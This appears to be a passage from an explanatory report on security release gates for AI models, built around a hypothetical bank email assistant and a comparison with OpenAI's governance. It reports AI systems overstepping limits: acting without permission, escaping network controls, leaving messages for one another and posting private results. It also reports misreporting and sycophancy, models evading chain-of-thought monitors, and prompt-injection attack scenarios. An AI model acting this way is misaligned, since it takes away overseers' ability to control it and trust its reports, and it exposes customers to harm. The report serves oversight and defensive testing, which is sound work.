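The bank decides before testing when it may stop early. It can block a release as soon as the seventh false promise appears, because later results cannot reduce the total to six. This saves time without changing either error rate. One confirmed unauthorised refund is likewise enough to fail the refund test, although the team may want to keep testing so that it can fix several weaknesses at once.

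Stopping early to pass a model is riskier. In the earlier test with 400 attempts and a limit of 22, a model with a true rate of 8% passes about 3% of the time. If the team could also pass it after five or fewer successes in the first 100 attempts, that chance would rise to at least 18%.

A sequential test allows early passes without this problem. The best-known one, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, keeps a running total. To distinguish a 4% attack success rate from an 8% one, with an error rate of about 5% each way, the team adds 0.693 for each successful attack and subtracts 0.0426 for each failed one. It blocks the release if the total reaches 2.94 and passes it if the total reaches −2.94. The release would pass if the first 70 attacks all failed, and five early successes would block it. On average, the test takes roughly 200 attempts for a 4% model and 160 for an 8% model, compared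 with 400 for the fixed test.

The team has to run the attacks in random order, because a batch of easy ones at the start could end the test too soon. It also has to set a maximum number of attempts, because the total can stay between the two limits for a long time if the model's rate is between 4% and 8%. A release that reaches the maximum without a verdict goes on hold.

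## The security review and sign-off

A new model that stays within every limit still needs a named person's approval before the bank releases it. The limits cover only what the team decided to measure, so the reviewer has to look for what the team left out.

### What a reviewer adds

Suppose the replacement model has passed its tests with four medium findings open. The reviewer works in the bank's security department and had no part in building the assistant. Part of the reviewer's job is to look for attacks that nobody tried, such as instructions hidden in an image. The reviewer can then ask for image tests or have the bank's code remove attachments before the model receives them.

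The reviewer also considers the open findings together, because the team rated them one at a time. For example, one medium-severity finding might let a sender redirect the assistant's replies to a new address, and another might make the assistant add an account summary that nobody requested. An attacker who combined them could receive a customer's account data, which would be a critical finding.

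Some findings stay open because the bank relies on a compensating control, a measure elsewhere in the system that limits the damage. The reviewer checks that the control is part of the release and that the team tested the assistant with it switched on. Using a second copy of the same model to check refunds is a weak control, because a deceptive email that works on the first copy may also work on the second. Staff approval is stronger, but only if staff have time to check each refund, and three hundred refunds a day at a minute each would take five hours.

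Finally, the reviewer asks whether the test was fair. The records should show that the team set the limits before the first run, reported every run and used an attacker that could break an unprotected copy of the assistant.

The reviewer's judgement should be able to make the gate stricter but not more lenient. If a reviewer could excuse a failed limit by calling the result unrepresentative, the limit would do little to stop a release under deadline pressure. The bank therefore allows exceptions only through a waiver. OpenAI is similarly cautious about dangerous capabilities. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it meets new AI laws, says that OpenAI bases its conclusions on all the evidence as well as test scores, and that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

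### The evidence file

The reviewer works from an evidence file, which the team completes before asking for approval.

| Part of the file | Contents | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Model and configuration | Exact model version, instructions, tools, filters and settings | They match what the bank will release |
| Changes | Every difference from the last approved release | The team ran the tests that each change requires |
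| Sweep | Results for each probe on the old and new models, with unusable replies | Both models had the same tests |
| Scenarios | Attempts, successes and the attacker's tools and knowledge | No critical scenario is missing |
| Open findings | Severity, owner, due date and any compensating control | Ratings are consistent, and findings do not combine into something worse |
| Test limits | Attacks not tried, upper bounds on success rates and known judge errors | The claims are no stronger than the evidence |
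| Rollback plan | Triggers, the person on call and the old model's retirement date | Someone has practised the rollback |

A program should copy the configuration from the system, because an engineer who types the model's name from memory could attach good results to the wrong model. The reviewer also needs access to the full logs and reads a random sample of replies, because a summary prepared by the product team may leave out an awkward result.

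Developers compile similar files. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for models that could contribute to severe harm, requires a Capabilities Report with test results and, for models that reach a threshold, a Safeguards Report. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, evidence that the safeguards work, an estimate of the remaining risk and any notable limits of the information.

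Under its newer governance framework, OpenAI also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that reasoning. The bank can do the same in a few lines. Its approval might depend on the $200 refund limit, the absence of a tool for changing addresses and text-only emails. If any of these changed, staff would know the old reasoning no longer applied.

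### Decisions and the rules behind them

The bank's reviewer can make four decisions.

| Decision | Reason | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The evidence supports release | Rollout begins with the configuration in the file |
| Approve with conditions | The risk is acceptable only with a restriction, such as staff approval of refunds | Rollout begins once the restriction works |
| Hold | Evidence is missing or contradictory | The team supplies it, or the hold becomes a block after five working days |
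| Reject | The evidence shows an unacceptable risk | The team changes the product or picks another model, then returns to the gate |

New evidence can lift a hold on the same configuration, whereas a rejected configuration has to change before the team tests it again.

The security reviewer should not report to the product's manager or earn a bonus for meeting the release date. A small company with one product team could ask an engineer from another department to do the review, or hire an outsider. The reviewer also needs the technical power to block a release, because the review is only advisory if an engineer can release the model without the reviewer's approval.

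The written decision names the approver and gives the reason in enough detail for a colleague to challenge it later. "Risk accepted" is too vague. A useful reason might be that none of 299 fixed attacks obtained a refund, two adaptive campaigns also failed, and refunds above $50 will need staff approval for the first month.

An approval applies to one configuration and lapses if the model, instructions, tools, filters or settings change. The bank's release software can enforce this by computing a checksum of them all and blocking any version whose checksum differs from the approved one. Small edits can then be reapproved quickly with the short regression set. A checksum doesn't reveal a silent update, so an alarm from the bank's change detector should also reopen the approval.

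Approval should expire after a fixed period, such as six months, even if nothing has changed, because attackers keep finding new methods. For its most capable models under EU law, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its risk report. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. The first exception would be unsuitable for the bank, because an unchanged model can become easier to attack when someone publishes a new technique.

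### Waivers

Suppose the new model makes false promises of compensation in 2% of attempts, twice the bank's ceiling, and the team wants a waiver to release it anyway. The expected loss doubles from $1,000 to $2,000 a month, so a two-month waiver would cost about $2,000 more than planned.

The person who grants the waiver should be responsible for that loss and senior enough to refuse. The product manager can request the waiver but not grant it. The periods in this table are invented.

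| Severity | Who may grant a waiver | Longest period |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The reviewer | 90 days |
| Medium | Head of security | 60 days |
| High | Head of security and the executive who owns the product, jointly | 30 days |
| Critical | Nobody | – |

The record identifies the finding and the exact configuration, and explains why the bank cannot fix the problem before release. It also names the person responsible for the fix and describes the compensating control, with a test result showing that it works. The bank decides in advance what will happen on the expiry date. A reminder email is easy to ignore, so the release software should switch off the affected feature unless someone has recorded a fix or a renewal.

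The bank should also limit renewals, because a 60-day waiver renewed six times lasts more than a year. It could allow one renewal, with approval from someone more senior than the original approver. Someone should review all current waivers together, since ten small exceptions can leave a product with little protection.

There are good reasons to exclude critical findings from waivers. A successful test has already shown that the attack works, and an attacker can repeat it from the day of release. Customers whose data leaks bear much of the harm, although they had no say in the waiver. An exception for urgent releases would probably be used more and more often, because every release near a retirement date looks urgent.

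The main drawback of an absolute rule is that it gives the team another reason to downgrade a critical finding to high, so the independent severity rating matters even more. The rule could also keep a more vulnerable old model in use, unless the bank restricts the new model enough to make the attack fail.

OWASP's override for pre-designated staff is more flexible in an emergency, but the protection then depends on who those staff are and how often they use the override.

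### Rollout and rollback

An approved model should still start with a small share of the emails. If the assistant receives 10,000 emails a day and the bank gives 1% of them to the new model, the model will handle 700 in a week. If it mishandles one ordinary email in 200, there is a 97% chance that it will mishandle at least one that week (1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰), though staff still have to notice the mistake.

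A small rollout is much less likely to reveal a security weakness. If 20 of each day's emails are hostile and the new model receives 1% of all emails, there is about a 25% chance that it receives none of the week's 140 hostile emails (0.99¹⁴⁰). Testers should therefore keep attacking the test copy with new emails during the rollout, and a week without incidents should not count as evidence that the model resists attack.

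Sending only 1% of emails to the new model also doesn't keep out a persistent attacker, who has a 63% chance of reaching it at least once in 100 emails. A limit on total losses works even if no one notices the attack. The bank might cap the new model's refunds at $2,000 a day and send further requests to staff.

The team also agrees in advance on what will stop the rollout.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
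| Confirmed unauthorised refund or data leak | Switch off the tool involved and return all email to the old model |
| Suspicious refund that staff cannot explain within 30 minutes | Switch off refunds during the investigation |
| Filter alerts at twice the old model's rate for an hour | Stop increasing the new model's share and investigate |
| More honest requests fail than on the old model | Stay at the current stage until the team finds the cause |

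The 30-minute rule follows one at OpenAI, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is a false positive. OpenAI's rule covers its more capable models when they are trained or tested with tools, and its Astra model whenever it uses tools. The rule is a good default because teams pause when they are unsure. However, the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers.

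To roll back, the bank has to restore the old instructions, tools and filters along with the old model. The team may have rewritten them for the new model, and the old model has never passed the gate with the rewritten versions. OpenAI's security controls for its more capable models also include rollback procedures and records of every change. A rollback cannot recover refunds or recall emails, which is another reason to limit losses from the start.

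The bank can't roll back to the old model once the provider retires it, so the bank should keep that model ready for about a month after the rollout ends. This overlap means the first sweep has to start within nine weeks of the retirement notice instead of 13. The evidence file should also name what the bank will use in an emergency after the retirement date, such as a second approved model.

### Who decides at OpenAI

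OpenAI gives the recommendation, the decision and the oversight to different people. Its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from several parts of the company, makes the recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees it.

| Body | Role | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAG | Recommends | Reviews the evidence and recommends release, more tests or stronger safeguards | Company leadership appoints its members and chair, and can decide without it |
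| Chief executive or delegate | Decides | Accepts the remaining risk and approves or refuses release | The board can reverse the decision |
| Safety and Security Committee, with the full board | Oversees | The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can order a different course | Much of its information comes from company leadership |

OpenAI explicitly denies SAG the ability to "filibuster", so the group cannot delay a release by withholding its advice. Under the bank's rule, by contrast, an unresolved hold becomes a block. SAG members serve one-year terms, which the company's leaders can renew. The people who want to release a model can therefore replace advisers who object, though the framework contains no evidence that they have done so.

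The board committee is further removed from product development. OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and said that company leaders would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. Employees are another check because they can report suspected violations and, subject to some limits, request a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation.

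The framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer governance framework uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Refund fraud at one bank falls far below both, so OpenAI's approval of a model under these policies gives the bank almost no evidence about its own assistant.

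The two gates also treat small changes differently. If the original model was below the High capability threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for fine-tuned or compressed versions unless it has reason to expect a significant increase in capability. This makes sense for a policy about dangerous capabilities, but the bank has a different concern, because a compressed model can become easier to attack without becoming more capable.

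More recently, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from sealed research systems to employees and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to the post, SAG "may" review the resulting decisions. This is weaker than the 2025 framework, under which SAG reviews every covered deployment. The difference may only be because the post includes internal stages, some of which the framework doesn't cover.

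In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. The new version does not appear to be out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, still applies the existing framework, and no post on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from October 7 to November 9 announces a replacement.

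The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, where a model could create new routes to severe harm. Astra reached that level for cybersecurity in September. OpenAI published safeguards for Astra, but without the new framework, outsiders cannot tell whether SAG's role or the decision rules will change.

### Other approval bodies

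Microsoft reviews AI releases separately from the final security review it has used since Windows Server 2003. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* covers reviews of every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, and of every release of its own Phi models. The two processes overlap for products like the bank's assistant. According to the *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, Microsoft's security process and AI rules both now include new ways of identifying threats from AI agents.

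From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release, or about ten per working day. It also supported more than 450 reviews of what it calls Sensitive Uses, over 30% of which involved agents. This shows that a large company can review releases routinely, but the count doesn't measure how careful the reviews were.

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which combined the developer's release gate with the deployer's. Microsoft said in 2023 that models crossing agreed capability thresholds needed a review before their first release or before deployment in another product. The board reviewed GPT-4, among other models. Most deployers have no such influence over their providers and have to run their own gate.

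In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, the US standards agency NIST asks organisations to determine whether a system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should proceed. It also makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk and asks organisations to assign responsibility for switching off systems that depart from their intended use. Each organisation sets its own limits and chooses its own approver, so a bank could follow this guidance with either a strict gate or a very lenient one.

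Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given their internal bodies different powers over deployment. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy a model. They informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, before deploying it. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Google could make a model that had reached a critical capability level generally available only after a corporate governance body had judged its safety case adequate.

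On paper, Google's arrangement is stricter than OpenAI's because the safety case requires the reviewing body's approval, not just its advice. But Google chooses the body's members, so it is less independent than an outside regulator would be.

### Objections to sign-off

Reviewers may approve whatever reaches them. A high approval rate doesn't prove this, since a good product team might submit only releases that are ready. The bank can test for this by occasionally giving reviewers a file with a planted defect, such as results from the wrong model, and making sure that release cannot go live. A reviewer who notices half of such defects has about a 3% chance of missing five in a row (0.5⁵), so someone who misses all five is probably not reading the files closely.

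Commercial pressure can also shorten the review. In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly reduced the time it spent on safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, replied that automation had helped the company find "a good balance". Automation can make tests faster, but it does less to speed up reviewers' judgement of unfamiliar evidence.

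According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that does the assessments. OpenAI denies this.

OpenAI has made decisions that cost it money, including pausing training and holding back a model. In InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company says it accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It proposes common standards so that careful companies are not disadvantaged, but does not say how anyone would enforce them.

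OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, conclude that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions make it harder to relax the requirements quietly, but a competitor's conduct can still weaken the standard, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

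The bank's chief executive can overrule a reviewer's objection, except on critical findings, so an objection may achieve little. The usual argument for this power is that someone has to be accountable for the whole decision, including the harm that a delay might cause, and that when a committee decides, it can happen that nobody takes responsibility. This is a reasonable argument for letting an executive decide, but it gives little reason to let them do so privately. The bank therefore requires a written reason for every override and sends a copy to the board.

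Outside assessors can make overrides more visible. In November 2026, OpenAI gave Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce access to some of its internal models, data and staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The assessors investigate and publish their findings, but OpenAI still decides whether to release a model.

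Their access also has limits. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, so readers at least know that something is missing.

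The hardest objection for the bank is that a delay can itself be unsafe, so a long review that finds nothing could do more harm than good. In the earlier example, a refund attack works 3% of the time on the old model and 1% on the new one. If thieves send 1,000 emails a month, each month of delay leads to 20 extra fraudulent refunds, which cost the bank $4,000.

But the bank had to test both models to know that the new one is better, and a lower rate of refund fraud doesn't rule out a new data leak. In the comparisons of successive models described earlier, the newer model was safer in only 11 of 19 cases. If the old model is dangerous, the bank can restrict its refund tool the same day, which removes most of the risk of waiting.

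For urgent cases, the bank can use a faster route in which reviewers keep the same power to block a release. OpenAI has a faster route for risks that develop quickly, in which SAG handles the report urgently. At the bank, a reviewer could approve an emergency replacement within a day if it had passed the critical scenarios. The approval would require refunds to stay off and would expire after two weeks, during which the team would finish the full sweep.

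## Releases that were held back, restricted or reversed

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it in April 2025. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra but gave only a small group access to its strongest hacking abilities, and later that month newspapers reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Each time, OpenAI's staff had to decide how much weight to give the test results.

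### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that was meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One of the changes added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the signal that had kept the model from flattering people. The new version praised users too readily, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

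Before launch, automated test results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress.

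OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few people's unease. It chose to rely on the metrics, which it later described as "the wrong call". The post-mortem doesn't name who made the decision.

The live trial was a poor way to settle the matter because people often like being flattered. The bank could make the same mistake, since customers would give high ratings to an assistant that paid every refund they asked for. The bank's rules allow a reviewer's doubts to make the gate stricter, so the testers' comments would rightly have led to a hold and tests for flattery. But OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so it's hard to know how many good releases such a rule would delay.

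The rollout reached all users by April 25, and by Sunday, April 27, OpenAI recognized that there was a problem. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer of them only if OpenAI had also measured something besides whether users liked the answers.

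In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised better training, more user testing and more control over the model's personality. It did not disclose until its second account, on May 2, that staff testing the model had raised a concern before the launch and that the company had gone ahead anyway.

In the second account, OpenAI also said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect or came from people's impressions. It would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce small updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the effects to be subtle.

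### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI acted on GPT-6 Astra before it had a firm result. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

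OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It also paused some training of its newest models for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI stopped research jobs that could run code or use tools able to reach the internet, and assessed each one before letting it resume. OpenAI restarted its large training run on August 28.

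By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

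OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were strong enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who keeps trying could still get some requests through. OpenAI also relies on filters and access restrictions, so the refusal rate alone does not measure the risk.

Another test measured whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't work out how high Astra's true rate might be. But in a different test, the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra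 release over safety concerns*.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. It gave the most advanced cyber features first to a small group of testers, and planned to give other defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This resembles the bank's "approve with conditions", on a much larger scale. OpenAI did not say in its announcements who approved the release. Under its framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes that decision.

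On the day OpenAI released Astra, its *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed a weakness in one of the safeguards. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their step-by-step reasoning. Astra had more control over what it wrote in that reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes could. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had violated safety restrictions less often overall and the worst results came from tests that pushed it to misbehave.

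The safeguards also affect companies that build on Astra. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes flag legitimate work as misuse. When this happens in ChatGPT, a person may be able to review the action and continue, but through the API the task stops. If the bank adopted Astra, its assistant could stop after approving a refund but before telling the customer, so the bank would need to include interrupted tasks in its tests.

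### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed for long tasks with little supervision, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the release after safety tests. The New York Times published a similar report, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026).

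Most of the public evidence comes from the Journal's report and its interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The table separates her statements from the newspaper's. It draws on secondhand accounts from Mint, Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
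| OpenAI cancelled the October release | The Journal |
| The model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its actions | Jain, to the Journal |
| It did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations | Jain, to the Journal |
| It sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools unsafely | The Journal, describing OpenAI's tests |
| It was less prone to give up on difficult tasks | Jain, to the Journal |
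| OpenAI will train the underlying model further for later versions | The Journal |

The improvement and the failures may be related. A model that keeps working when a task gets difficult is more useful, but it may also keep working when it should stop and ask. Jain described having to trade off persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Averaging the two could have hidden the problem, as the bank's overall attack success rate hid the rise in refund fraud.

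The decision also fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update to let tests of deception block a launch, though the promise may not have caused it, because OpenAI had other reasons for caution. On September 20, a different model had evaded the internet restrictions on its training, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks. The Journal published its report one day before OpenAI's developer conference, so the cancellation probably had a commercial cost. The news accounts quote Jain but don't say who made the decision.

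OpenAI continued to release models. By November its news page listed GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra but not GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card, OpenAI's published safety report on the new model, it is similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. But thezvi quotes two exceptions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*: the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and it initially resisted jailbreaks less well, so OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses.

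OpenAI had therefore held back one model partly because it misreported its actions, then released another that was worse than GPT-6 Astra in a related way. The two decisions could be consistent if the second problem was much milder. Outsiders can't tell from the Journal's report because it did not name the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on. They could compare such decisions only if developers published the results and limits for the models they reject as well as those they release.

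It is also uncertain how well alignment tests predict behaviour in ordinary use. The system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. thezvi argues that similar scores could therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study whose results partly conflict with this argument. Models that scored better on a test also tended to do better in real use, and models that often tried to work out what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in the test. The tests can therefore still help rank models, even if the rates they produce are unreliable.

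### Reviews before internal use

A gate at public release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During a cybersecurity test, it got past the controls meant to keep it offline. Separate copies of the model left messages for one another in a service that stored software components, and used the same service to reach the internet. OpenAI says its later tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident.

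Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that another unreleased model, during ordinary work, ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

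In a post of November 18, 2026, OpenAI divides the path to a model's public release into three stages, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move. The table summarises the account in 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Checks before or during the stage | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers without internet access | Repeated attempts to break out, using OpenAI's strongest models | Containment and monitoring |
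| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and company systems | Tests of alignment and of how easily staff can monitor the model | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public's tasks and data | More safety tests, automated attacks and, for the most capable models, outside testers | Alignment, filters and later investigation |

A model could do much more damage after moving from research to internal deployment, because staff then use it for daily work and it could copy confidential files or alter the systems that OpenAI uses to build and run its products. One test before this step replays records of earlier programming work to see how the new model would have behaved. OpenAI had already required a blocking alignment test before staff used GPT-6 Astra, so the November post partly describes existing practice.

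Tests before internal use can't be fully relied on, because internal use is also how OpenAI found failures that its tests had missed. A sensible compromise is to give a few people limited, closely monitored access first and widen it as evidence accumulates. But Transformer notes that researchers often work with versions that lack the public model's guardrails, and that a malicious employee could still misuse these versions.

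The research stage needs its own checks. In the September 20 incident, a model in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It has since built a control system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but staff still have to decide to give that order.

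OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before they continue any large run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It calls full safety cases an aspiration. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines recommend blocking thresholds for models that recognise when they are being tested, and cover training but not deployment.

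The same reasoning applies to a pilot at the bank. If staff try the new model on real customer accounts before the security tests, an attack could cause a leak weeks before the public release. The bank should run the critical scenarios before it gives the model access to live accounts or the refund tool, even if only ten employees can use the model.

### Less time for testing

In April 2025, the same month as the GPT-4o update, The Decoder mentioned reports of shorter safety reviews at OpenAI. OpenAI defended itself by pointing to automation. It had just revised its framework to rely more on automated tests, which can keep up with frequent updates, and to add deeper reviews where needed.

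The GPT-4o case gives some support to both sides. More days of the same tests would probably not have helped, because none of them measured flattery. But while the automated tests looked good, people who had spent time talking to the model gave a warning, and with more time OpenAI could have turned their impressions into a test. Neither The Decoder nor OpenAI's post-mortem gives the length of the review, so they don't show that haste caused the failure.

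A tight schedule can also lead a team to test one version of a model and release another. OpenAI says it tests many adjustments separately, combines them and then evaluates the combined model before launch. That final evaluation is essential because the GPT-4o changes caused trouble only in combination. If a developer adjusts a model again after its final tests, the results apply to an earlier version. The bank's checksum prevents this for instructions and settings, but the bank has to trust the provider about the model itself.

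The pressure may now be easing at OpenAI. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which summarises an Axios report from November 2026, quotes a company spokesperson saying that new safety requirements could slow future releases. It also reports that some employees fear executives will put commercial interests ahead of safety. Outsiders could check both claims more easily if developers published the start and end dates of testing on the final version.

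### Missing cases

OpenAI made all three release decisions and supplied most of the evidence about them. Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. OpenAI chose which results to publish and could describe its own decisions favourably. But some of the evidence, such as the company ignoring testers' doubts, is embarrassing to OpenAI and therefore more believable.

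There is less evidence about deployers. Zang describes a Promptfoo customer's move to GPT-4.1, the fall in resistance to injection and the repairs that followed, but doesn't say whether a gate delayed the release. Maiorano's gate rejected two builds because of missing citations, not an attack. Neither is a well-documented case of a company refusing another firm's model on security grounds. Such a case would be especially useful to the bank, because a deployer has to decide on a model it can't retrain.

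Published cases also leave out many of the gate's mistakes, because nobody writes a post-mortem when a vulnerable model passes and the attacks go unnoticed. They can leave out its successes too, since a developer may reject a model without telling outsiders. Two cautious decisions and one bad one therefore don't establish how often OpenAI's gate works. ITPro reports that California's attorney general alleges the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 involving a loss of control at OpenAI. No court has yet tested that allegation, and the number covers more than release decisions.

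Outside assessors could fill part of the gap. Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and plans to publish two reports, according to the announcement that thezvi quotes. The team will examine whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. The first assessments focus on training and internal use, so they may reveal little about how OpenAI decides to release a model.

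Security failures are especially likely to be missing from the record. Hundreds of millions of people could see GPT-4o's flattery in their own conversations, and OpenAI recognised the problem within days. If an update had made a model easier to trick into revealing account data, ordinary users would not have noticed, and attackers who did would have had good reason to keep quiet.
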